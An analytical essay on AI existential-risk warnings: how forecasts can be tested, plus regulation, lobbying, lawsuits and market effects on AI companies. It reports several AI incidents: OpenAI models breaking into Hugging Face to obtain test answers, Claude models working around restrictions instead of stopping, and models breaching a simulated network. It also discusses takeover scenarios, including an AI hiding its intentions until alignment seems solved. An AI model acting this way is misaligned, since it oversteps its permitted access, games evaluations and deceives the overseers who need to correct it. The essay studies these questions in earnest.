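Surveys of AGI dates are hard to compare for the same reason. The AI researchers and the superforecasters who answered 2047 agreed only by coincidence. The researchers were thinking of machines that do every task, including physical ones, while the superforecasters were thinking of AI that beats highly skilled professionals at office work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a deeper objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and if they are right, nobody could ever say whether a prediction of it had come true. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and have tried to make testable predictions of their own. Their objection matters less for warnings that specify what an AI would do, such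 as take control of a country's power grid, because people could agree that this had happened without defining superintelligence.

### From sudden takeover to gradual disempowerment

The expected route to disaster has changed. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that a small team with little computing power would write after discovering a few deep insights. It would be able to improve its own code and would soon take over the world. When pressed on the scale of the jump, he thought it at least plausible that economic output could grow by a factor of 100 billion billion in little more than a week. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. As Garfinkel points out, AI has since developed more as Hanson expected, through enormous amounts of both, and many people in the field no longer find arguments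 for a sudden takeover convincing.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower disaster, which they called gradual disempowerment. In their account, no AI system has to seize power. As companies, governments and cultural institutions come to rely on AI instead of people, people lose the influence that came from being needed. The historian Rutger Bregman makes a similar argument in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He says rulers granted people rights partly because they needed people's taxes, labour and military service. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less, and many of them have become less democratic. The owners of AI systems that can work and fight might need everyone else even less.

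Gradual disempowerment is a different prediction from sudden takeover, with a different cause, speed and set of warning signs. Most people who predicted a sudden takeover have not claimed that they meant gradual disempowerment all along, which would be an evasion. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, and in *AI 2027* the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Gradual disempowerment is also easier to test, because economists can measure how much of national income goes to workers and how much of a government's revenue comes from taxing them. If AI does most office work and neither share falls, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

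### From extinction to "similarly bad outcomes"

Some warnings now cover more than death. Benthall (2026) takes the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase of Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers who supported Coxon, and asks what outcome could be "similarly bad". He breaks risk down as hazard (what does the damage) times exposure (what people stand to lose) times vulnerability (how easily the hazard can harm what is exposed), and complains that warnings about AI keep changing these. If someone uses AI to design a deadly virus, the immediate hazard is the virus, and better epidemiology might help more than rules for AI. When Hinton tells people who want to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species to "go ask a chicken", the loss he warns of has changed from life to control.

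Bostrom's definition of existential risk covered more than extinction from the start, so the broad wording is not a recent retreat. But Benthall is right that it makes forecasts harder to interpret. Someone who puts the chance of "extinction or similar" at 10 per cent might mean 9 per cent for a world in which AI systems govern people and 1 per cent for a world without people. A newspaper will probably report this as a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If machines later run most institutions and most people live comfortably, forecasters and critics could argue over whether the prediction had come true.

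His point about viruses is weaker. He supposes that if a virus is possible, someone will eventually make it without AI, so AI only brings the date forward. But the extra time matters if people use it to build defences, and AI may also let many more people make the virus.

### What quiet years can tell us

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), published in the political magazine Palladium, notes that people have often expected technology to destroy civilisation and that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", but adds that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning. The record is also less informative than it looks. Any list of past extinction predictions will consist entirely of false alarms, whether the danger was large or small, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. False alarms about disasters that leave survivors are better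 evidence of how reliable such predictions are.

The years since a warning are weak evidence too, unless the warning was very confident. Suppose someone says there is a 10 per cent risk of extinction within ten years, roughly as Hubinger does, and spreads it evenly at one percentage point a year. The chance of three quiet years is then 97 per cent. Suppose a listener starts at even odds between this view and the view that there is no risk at all, on which three quiet years are certain. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief in the warning after three quiet years should be:

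(0.5 × 0.97) ÷ (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.485 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 49%

Three years without a catastrophe lower the listener's belief by less than one percentage point. The same calculation gives larger changes for more confident warnings.

| Claimed risk within ten years | Chance of three quiet years | Belief in the claim after three quiet years | Belief after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 49% | 47% |
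| 50% | 85% | 46% | 33% |
| 90% | 73% | 42% | 9% |

A critic who says in 2029 that the warnings made in 2026 have been proved wrong will be mistaken about most of them, because even ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against them. But this also means the warnings will have hardly been tested, so the lack of a disproof does little to support them. Someone who predicts near-certain doom within a decade runs a much greater risk of being proved wrong, and should lose nearly all credibility if the prediction fails.

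The table also assumes that the risk is spread evenly across the years, which few forecasters believe. Most expect the danger to come after AI can do AI research by itself. On that view, the quiet years before then are not evidence either way, and the only way to test the warning in advance is to check what it implies about existing AI systems.

### Predictions that have come due

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to fail, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, have been grading them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI systems scoring 85 per cent on a well-known programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. By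 August 2026 they put overall progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. They admitted that China had not yet pooled its AI projects, though the scenario had predicted it would have by then, and that the public was paying less attention to AI than they had expected.

In November the forecasters said that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. That is one measure, estimated for one company, and they had previously graded it as the furthest behind. It does not show that the whole scenario is now ahead of schedule. The forecasters also grade their own work, although they publish the predictions and results for others to check.

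People who expected slower progress have made worse forecasts. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which its AI agents had found. Todd himself had expected AI to score 97 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2030, and it scored 94 per cent in September 2026. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert predicted a task that takes a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already completed tasks of 3.1 hours at that reliability.

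These results support the claim that AI will become extremely powerful, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it will harm anyone. The incidents of 2026 are more relevant. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network.

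People who warn about misalignment had long predicted that capable systems would get around restrictions that stood between them and a goal. Many security engineers would have predicted the same, because they expect any complicated software to do things its makers did not intend. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a listener thinks such incidents were 90 per cent likely if the theory of misalignment is right and 60 per cent likely if it is wrong. If the listener began at even odds, the incidents should raise their confidence in the theory to 60 per cent. If the models had become this capable and no such incident had occurred, that confidence should have fallen to 20 per cent. A prediction about existing systems is therefore a better test than waiting for the threat to arrive, because its failure could seriously weaken the case for the warnings in a way that a decade without the threat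 could not.

These incidents make the early steps of the argument for extinction risk more believable, but they add little support for the last steps. Entering an undefended network does not show that an AI system could keep control of one while people tried to remove it, let alone that it could kill people who live nowhere near a computer.

### Whether the sceptics move the goalposts

Bregman argues that the people who dismiss AI are the ones who keep changing their claims. He compares them to climate change deniers, who said first that the planet was not warming, then that people were not causing it, and then that it would not be so bad. He says AI sceptics began by calling chatbots "stochastic parrots" that only imitate. Then they said that AI could mimic but would never reason, then that no serious business was using it, and then that it was all a financial bubble.

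The evidence so far is against most of these claims. AI has solved a problem that no mathematician had solved, which a system that could only imitate would be unlikely to do. By Bregman's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026, so businesses are evidently using AI. He also explains that a much-quoted finding that 95 per cent of corporate AI trials fail is misleading, because it counts the 80 per cent of companies that never tried as failures. Of the companies that did try, about a quarter succeeded within six months. The claim about a bubble is still open, because a company can have many customers and still spend more on data centres than it will ever earn back.

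Bregman overstates his case in places. He writes that AI capabilities are doubling every three months, but by his figures, the length of coding task that AI can complete rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. That is a doubling every four to five months, which is slower than he claims but still extremely fast.

He also doesn't quite prove that anyone made a claim, saw it fail and quietly replaced it with another. He names Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru for the early claims and nobody for the later ones, so the sequence may only show that different people doubt AI for different reasons. Bender seems to have kept her position, since in May 2026 she was still calling the industry's claims of power unsubstantiated. Gary Marcus was wrong to dismiss as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that AI would soon make such breakthroughs in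 mathematics. But a mathematical proof does not answer Marcus's later argument that nobody has explained how a hostile AI would manage to kill every human.

The same standard applies to people who warn of extinction, and some of them meet it less well. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky relied heavily on a theorem in economics, which is roughly that anyone whose choices are consistent behaves as if they were maximising a single quantity. He inferred that an advanced AI would pursue some goal single-mindedly. Critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah answered that almost any behaviour can be described as maximising something, so the theorem is of very little use in predicting what an AI will do. Garfinkel notes that people now seldom use the argument. Yudkowsky's confidence nevertheless rose, from around 50 per cent in the early 2010s to near certainty by 2022. A critic may well wonder what would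 ever lower it, since it rose even as the reasons for it changed.

An AI's good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the AI might be hiding its intentions. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI behaves impeccably until "it looks like alignment was solved", and then exterminates humanity. Good behaviour therefore proves little. But people who treat bad behaviour as evidence of danger must treat good behaviour as at least slight evidence of safety, or they are no longer testing their theory. They can reasonably say how slight that evidence is, and they can look for evidence that an AI would find harder to fake, such as measurements of what happens inside it.

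In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) begins his case against doom with the scenario's ending. He notes in late November that the forecasters' most likely year was about six weeks away. This test is a little unfair, because they expected AI to become superhuman in 2027, and the killing in the scenario comes in mid-2030. Pinker also separates "AI safety" from "AI doom". An engineer may work hard to stop AI systems from breaking into websites and still think it absurd that they will exterminate us. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance of extermination at between one in five and one in three.

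Pinker's main reason for doubt, set out in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that such scenarios confuse intelligence with motivation. He argued that being clever does not make anyone want to dominate others, and that engineers, unlike evolution, have no reason to build in such a desire. The usual reply is that an AI could be dangerous without it. In *AI 2027*, the machines kill people for being "too much of an impediment" to building factories and solar panels. The break-in at Hugging Face is more relevant to this disagreement than any predicted date. OpenAI's models had no ambition to rule anyone and attacked the company because it had the answers to a test they were taking. Pinker could reply that people discovered the attack and could then fix its causes, as engineers have done with every earlier technology, and that this would fail only if an AI did something irreversible before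 anyone noticed.

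## What warnings have done to AI companies in law, money and politics

If talk of existential risk keeps AI builders in power, its effects should be visible in the laws that govern them, the money they spend on elections and the prices investors pay for their shares. Critics most often predict regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For that to happen in AI, builders would have to ask for rules, get them and end up better protected from rivals.

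### From Altman's licence to California's SB 53

In May 2023, Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. A company that used fear of future systems to protect its present products would do both. But Congress never created the agency, so the proposal brought OpenAI no protection.

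AI companies disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if they neglected precautions and a catastrophe followed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

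Most of the companies fought a bill that dealt only with catastrophes, though they should have welcomed it if they were using talk of extinction to distract legislators from present harms. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, opposed it, as did Meta, whose leaders had not signed. Anthropic's position is harder to interpret because its amendments made the bill milder, and a company can weaken a bill through qualified support as well as opposition.

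By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about licences. He told senators it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI, according to the Washington Post.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, that September. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not and asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* calls the law "very relaxed" because developers may write and amend their own safety standards, as long as they act in good faith and are open about their approach. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic was taking in every 12 minutes by May 2026, based on Bregman's revenue figures.

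A law this weak could be a sign of capture. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires, so it gave up little by supporting the law. But the law does little to keep out newcomers, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It may not constrain the large companies much either. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Dispatches that OpenAI was "just testing the law" when it released a coding model whose safeguards, judging by the company's own test report, fell short of the law's standards. Her group asked California's attorney general to investigate.

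### The fight over state laws and the money behind it

Companies that dislike state laws such as SB 53 can try to get Congress to override them, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting any federal rules instead. Amodei campaigned against the ban, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 to 1. A draft executive order with a similar aim leaked in November, and the White House put it on hold, according to an article carried by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado. Trump signed an order in December. Dispatches reports that his March 2026 plans made some concessions on child safety and electricity bills but would still override state regulation.

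AI companies and their investors also funded political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. The table lists the sums each side announced early in the campaign for the 2026 midterms.

| Who paid | Announced sum | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's investment firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | More than $100 million (August 2025) | Leading the Future, which wants one light national standard instead of state laws |
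| Meta | Tens of millions of dollars (from September 2025) | Committees that back state candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $20 million (February 2026) | Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards |

Most of this money opposed the kind of law that the warnings call for. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for the most advanced models. If AI builders in general expected fear of catastrophe to bring them favourable laws, they would have little reason to spend so much against the people proposing safety laws. OpenAI's leaders were also divided, as its president paid to defeat regulation after its chief executive had warned of extinction.

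The accusation of capture also came from inside the government. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He cited Anthropic's support for state regulation, which he thought was damaging start-ups. Anthropic did want such laws. But Sacks was one of its most powerful regulators, and his public attack suggests that it had not captured them.

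Anthropic's detailed proposals also differ from what an established company mainly seeking protection would ask for. Such a company would prefer one weak federal law that overrides the states, and immunity from lawsuits for anyone who complies. Amodei rejects both in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and says that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Such positions are easy to take in an essay, and nobody will know how firmly Anthropic holds them until a state passes a law that seriously hurts the company.

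Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Democrats were stressing the need to regulate AI. This was a poor result for opponents of regulation, but voters had many other concerns, and Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic's warnings about its own product seem to have hurt it directly in 2026. In April it announced that it would not release a new model, Mythos, to the public because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. It gave access only to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare defences. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June to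 this announcement.

The order set up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed Mythos and its publicly available counterpart, Fable, under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) covers both the launch of the new Mythos 5 and its federal suspension in a single monthly briefing.

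The April announcement was about hacking, however, and the administration had another quarrel with Anthropic. On 27 February it had designated the company a supply-chain threat and banned it from government contracts, because Anthropic would not let the government use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and used the controls to punish a company they disliked. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

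If Transformer is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for refusing the military. Anthropic's warning still made the punishment easier, because the government would have struggled to justify restricting a model that its maker had called harmless. Competitors could learn from this to say less about the dangers of their own models.

OpenAI soon had a similar experience. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in June it did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default". The White House approved a general release on 8 July.

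Three years after asking for licences, Altman objected when he had to get something like one. But he had asked for an agency that would publish its standards, and the officials who made requests of him published none. Other companies had a similar complaint. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the industry had bet heavily on Trump's promise to leave it alone, and some people in it now wished for the kind of regulation it had under Biden.

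### Who gains from de facto licensing

The best-known name for this system comes from *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare article by Adam Conner. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' analysis, so the two are one opinion. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, independently describes the order as establishing an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy", made through decisions about single companies with no clear rules.

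Just Security explains that Trump's order could not have created compulsory licences, because it cited no existing law that would allow them and Congress had passed no new one. The pressure on companies came from the export controls. Once Commerce had used them against Anthropic, every other company could guess what might happen if it refused a voluntary request. The administration finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August but did not publish them. In October Conner was still asking which models the scheme covered and who was allowed to read the details.

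AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes the usual argument that such a system will protect large companies, because government licensing can become a "competitive moat" that keeps out the next generation of innovators. A secret system may keep them out more thoroughly than a published one, because a start-up can hire a lawyer to read a regulation but needs access to officials to learn about unwritten requirements. Altman and Hassabis had such access. On 17 June, five days after the action against Anthropic, both sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting in Évian. The limited releases also favoured big companies, because Amazon, Apple and Microsoft could use Mythos before smaller competitors.

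The same system weakens each leading company's position with the president. Conner imagines Trump holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested, or giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democrats. Licensing could therefore protect AI builders as a group from newcomers and still let a politician decide which of them prospers. These accounts include no example of a small developer that the system has kept out, so that protection remains a prediction, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to hold back products.

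The system was officials' response to what Mythos could do to computer networks, not to fear of extinction. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Even a government that had never heard of superintelligence might have wanted to see such a model before foreign spies did.

International declarations are better evidence that the warnings give companies a voice, because companies sign these safety declarations alongside states. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. Companies that help write the rules are likely to prefer such wording. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the companies that did gained little influence over the governments that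 matter most to them.

### When a company's warnings become evidence against it

Müller and Spielkamp argue that extinction threatens no company's business model. That argument looked strong as long as nobody could sue over a disaster that had not happened. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, tried to do something similar by asking a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) emphasises biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the complaint also warns of a permanent loss of control.

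The complaint cites AI company leaders Amodei and Musk on the possible destruction of civilisation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Swenson notes that Amodei has estimated a one-in-four chance that things go very badly, and that Musk said on Fox News in 2023 that AI could cause "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs argue that no other industry is allowed to treat the development of products that "could kill us all" as inevitable.

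Because the worst has not happened, the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair competition. They say that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, and that the nonprofits have had to divert resources from other work as a result. They point to AI agents that have already attacked government websites. A judge may well find this argument too indirect, or think that legislators should decide the future of AI. Even so, the companies' lawyers now have a reason to ask executives to stop talking about extinction.

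Warnings can also hurt companies whose leaders didn't make them. Meta is a defendant although none of its top leaders signed the 2023 statement, so Amodei's words can hurt it in court. This may help explain why companies that play down the danger resent those that advertise it.

Other cases began with harms to users. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT. The state says the chatbot has given information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. In September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight more states sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want fines and an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that such AI is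 aligned with human values. These states have used existing harms to seek limits on future systems, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic expected the investigation might bring significant costs. A company that presents itself as careful faces a particular risk because it makes more safety promises that investigators can compare with its conduct.

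Warnings may earn AI companies little goodwill. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that when dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about threats from AI, Public Citizen accused them of having spent years trying to block regulation. The group's director of federal AI policy said in a statement that the companies wanted to "cry for help when the dangers they helped create come knocking".

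### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, in a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

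The AI Futures Project calculated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. The median estimate was two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and use whatever they find in the training run that starts in January.

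Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would delay superintelligence, and Lifland estimated how much they would delay two earlier milestones.

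| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | No separate estimate |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement does not confirm that the model is right. Lifland's figures also assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration. By these estimates, the short wait, which got less attention, matters more than the six-week delay.

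People who fear extinction were mostly unimpressed. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose to do 90 for now. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, instead imagines a car in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after reading the new essay he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a slowdown with China, but Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

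The delay costs Anthropic money because it postpones sales of the next model, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei is ready to extend it. A critic could still conclude that the delay is cheap publicity. Because it barely slows dangerous technology, it is weak evidence that fear governs the company's decisions, and better evidence that the company can afford to act on its fear a little.

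In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how Anthropic gains from a reputation for care. He writes that many employees joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in that practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and adds that it works better if Anthropic is the leading company. This comes close to admitting that safety helps Anthropic recruit and gives it a reason to stay ahead. But the advantage he describes comes from responsible practices, which a company could have without mentioning extinction. He also says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission.

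Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's "race to the top" encourages others to race to superintelligence too. He points out that even Amodei says a company can set a good example from second place.

The law that Amodei proposes would make the leading companies carry out risk assessments, undergo outside tests, and give evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic can bear these burdens and has already adopted some of the measures. The waiting period would be a poor way to protect its lead, because it would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than before. The company in front would have to leave its best research tool unused while a competitor caught up. Amodei would also let the government block both the release of a model and its use inside the company. That would give officials more power over Anthropic than they had in June, though he wants a defined procedure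 that would make it harder to use that power arbitrarily.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading that day, adding roughly $130 billion to the company's value on paper, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The shares had climbed 17 per cent on their first day and then fallen below the offer price within about a week, so a rise of 8 per cent was not unusual and is weak evidence that warnings are profitable. Traders may also have reacted to other news, or decided that a six-week delay was shorter than they had feared.

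### Companies that warn and companies that don't

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company stressing existential risk, and OpenAI's leaders have also warned of it repeatedly. The best-known companies that play down the risk are Meta and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI agreed within a day, while Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had already dissented.

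| Company | Position on existential risk | Money | Dealings with the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns often | Worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading | Banned from government contracts in February 2026; two models withdrawn in June |
| OpenAI | Has warned since 2023, but its president funds opponents of regulation | Valued at $300 billion in March 2025 | Military contract in early 2026; GPT-5.6 held back for 12 days |
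| Meta | No leader signed the 2023 statement | Planned up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune | Mark Zuckerberg was a guest at Trump's inauguration |
| Nvidia | Chief executive rejected calls to slow down | First company worth $5 trillion, in October 2025 | Won permission to sell more advanced chips to China in December 2025 |

Anthropic's rise is the best evidence for the critics, because no company has warned more loudly and the warnings did not frighten investors away. It raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering ever, The Irish Times reports in *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and the first day's trading raised that to $1.75 trillion.

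The warnings may not have attracted investors either. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, and its value grew about 28-fold over the next 20 months. By Bregman's figures, its annualised revenue grew 45-fold between January 2025 and May 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue by the end. If fear had made Anthropic seem more valuable than its sales justified, we might expect them to be paying more. This is not conclusive, because investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a young company matures, and the price might have fallen further without the warnings.

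Nvidia became far more valuable than Anthropic without warning about the dangers of AI. It also had trouble with export controls in April 2025, when the government stopped it from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and it wrote off $4.5 billion. The government relented in July after Huang appealed to Trump, and in December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The government evidently listens to a company that plays down the danger, even on chip exports to China, where Amodei has asked it to stand firm.

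Companies that warn about AI have fared very differently. The day after the administration moved against Anthropic in February, OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified military systems. Musk's xAI also reached a deal for such systems. The heads of all three companies had said that AI might destroy civilisation, so the warnings cannot explain why Anthropic lost its contracts while the other two gained theirs. Anthropic had refused certain military uses, and the other two were willing to take its place.

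Four companies are too few to settle the matter statistically. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI both did better than Meta and Nvidia on some measure. There are six ways to choose two companies out of four, so if warnings made no difference, the two that warn would still take the top two places one time in six. To get below the usual threshold of one in 20, researchers would need at least seven companies, and every company that warns would have to do better than every company that doesn't.

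Comparing more companies would help only if they were otherwise similar, but Nvidia sells chips, Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and Anthropic sells access to its models. The companies also affect one another. If a warning attracts investors to Anthropic, Anthropic spends part of their money on computing power, and chip makers profit too. If the same warning leads to a lawsuit, Meta has to defend itself as well. Both effects make companies that warn look more like companies that don't, so a comparison could miss a benefit or harm to the whole industry. Still, the comparison shows that a company doesn't need to warn of extinction to hold a dominant position in AI, since Nvidia has one, and that warning doesn't guarantee good relations with the government.

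Some critics explain the companies' dominance with little reference to the warnings. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that talk of AGI presents a single, imminent future which "conveniently advances the interests of the companies claiming to build it". But it attributes the rise of Google, Meta and Microsoft to the data, computing infrastructure and money they had amassed, which let them outspend competitors or buy them. It notes that almost the same companies led the industry in 2025 as in 2023, and that OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. These advantages would remain if executives stopped talking about extinction.
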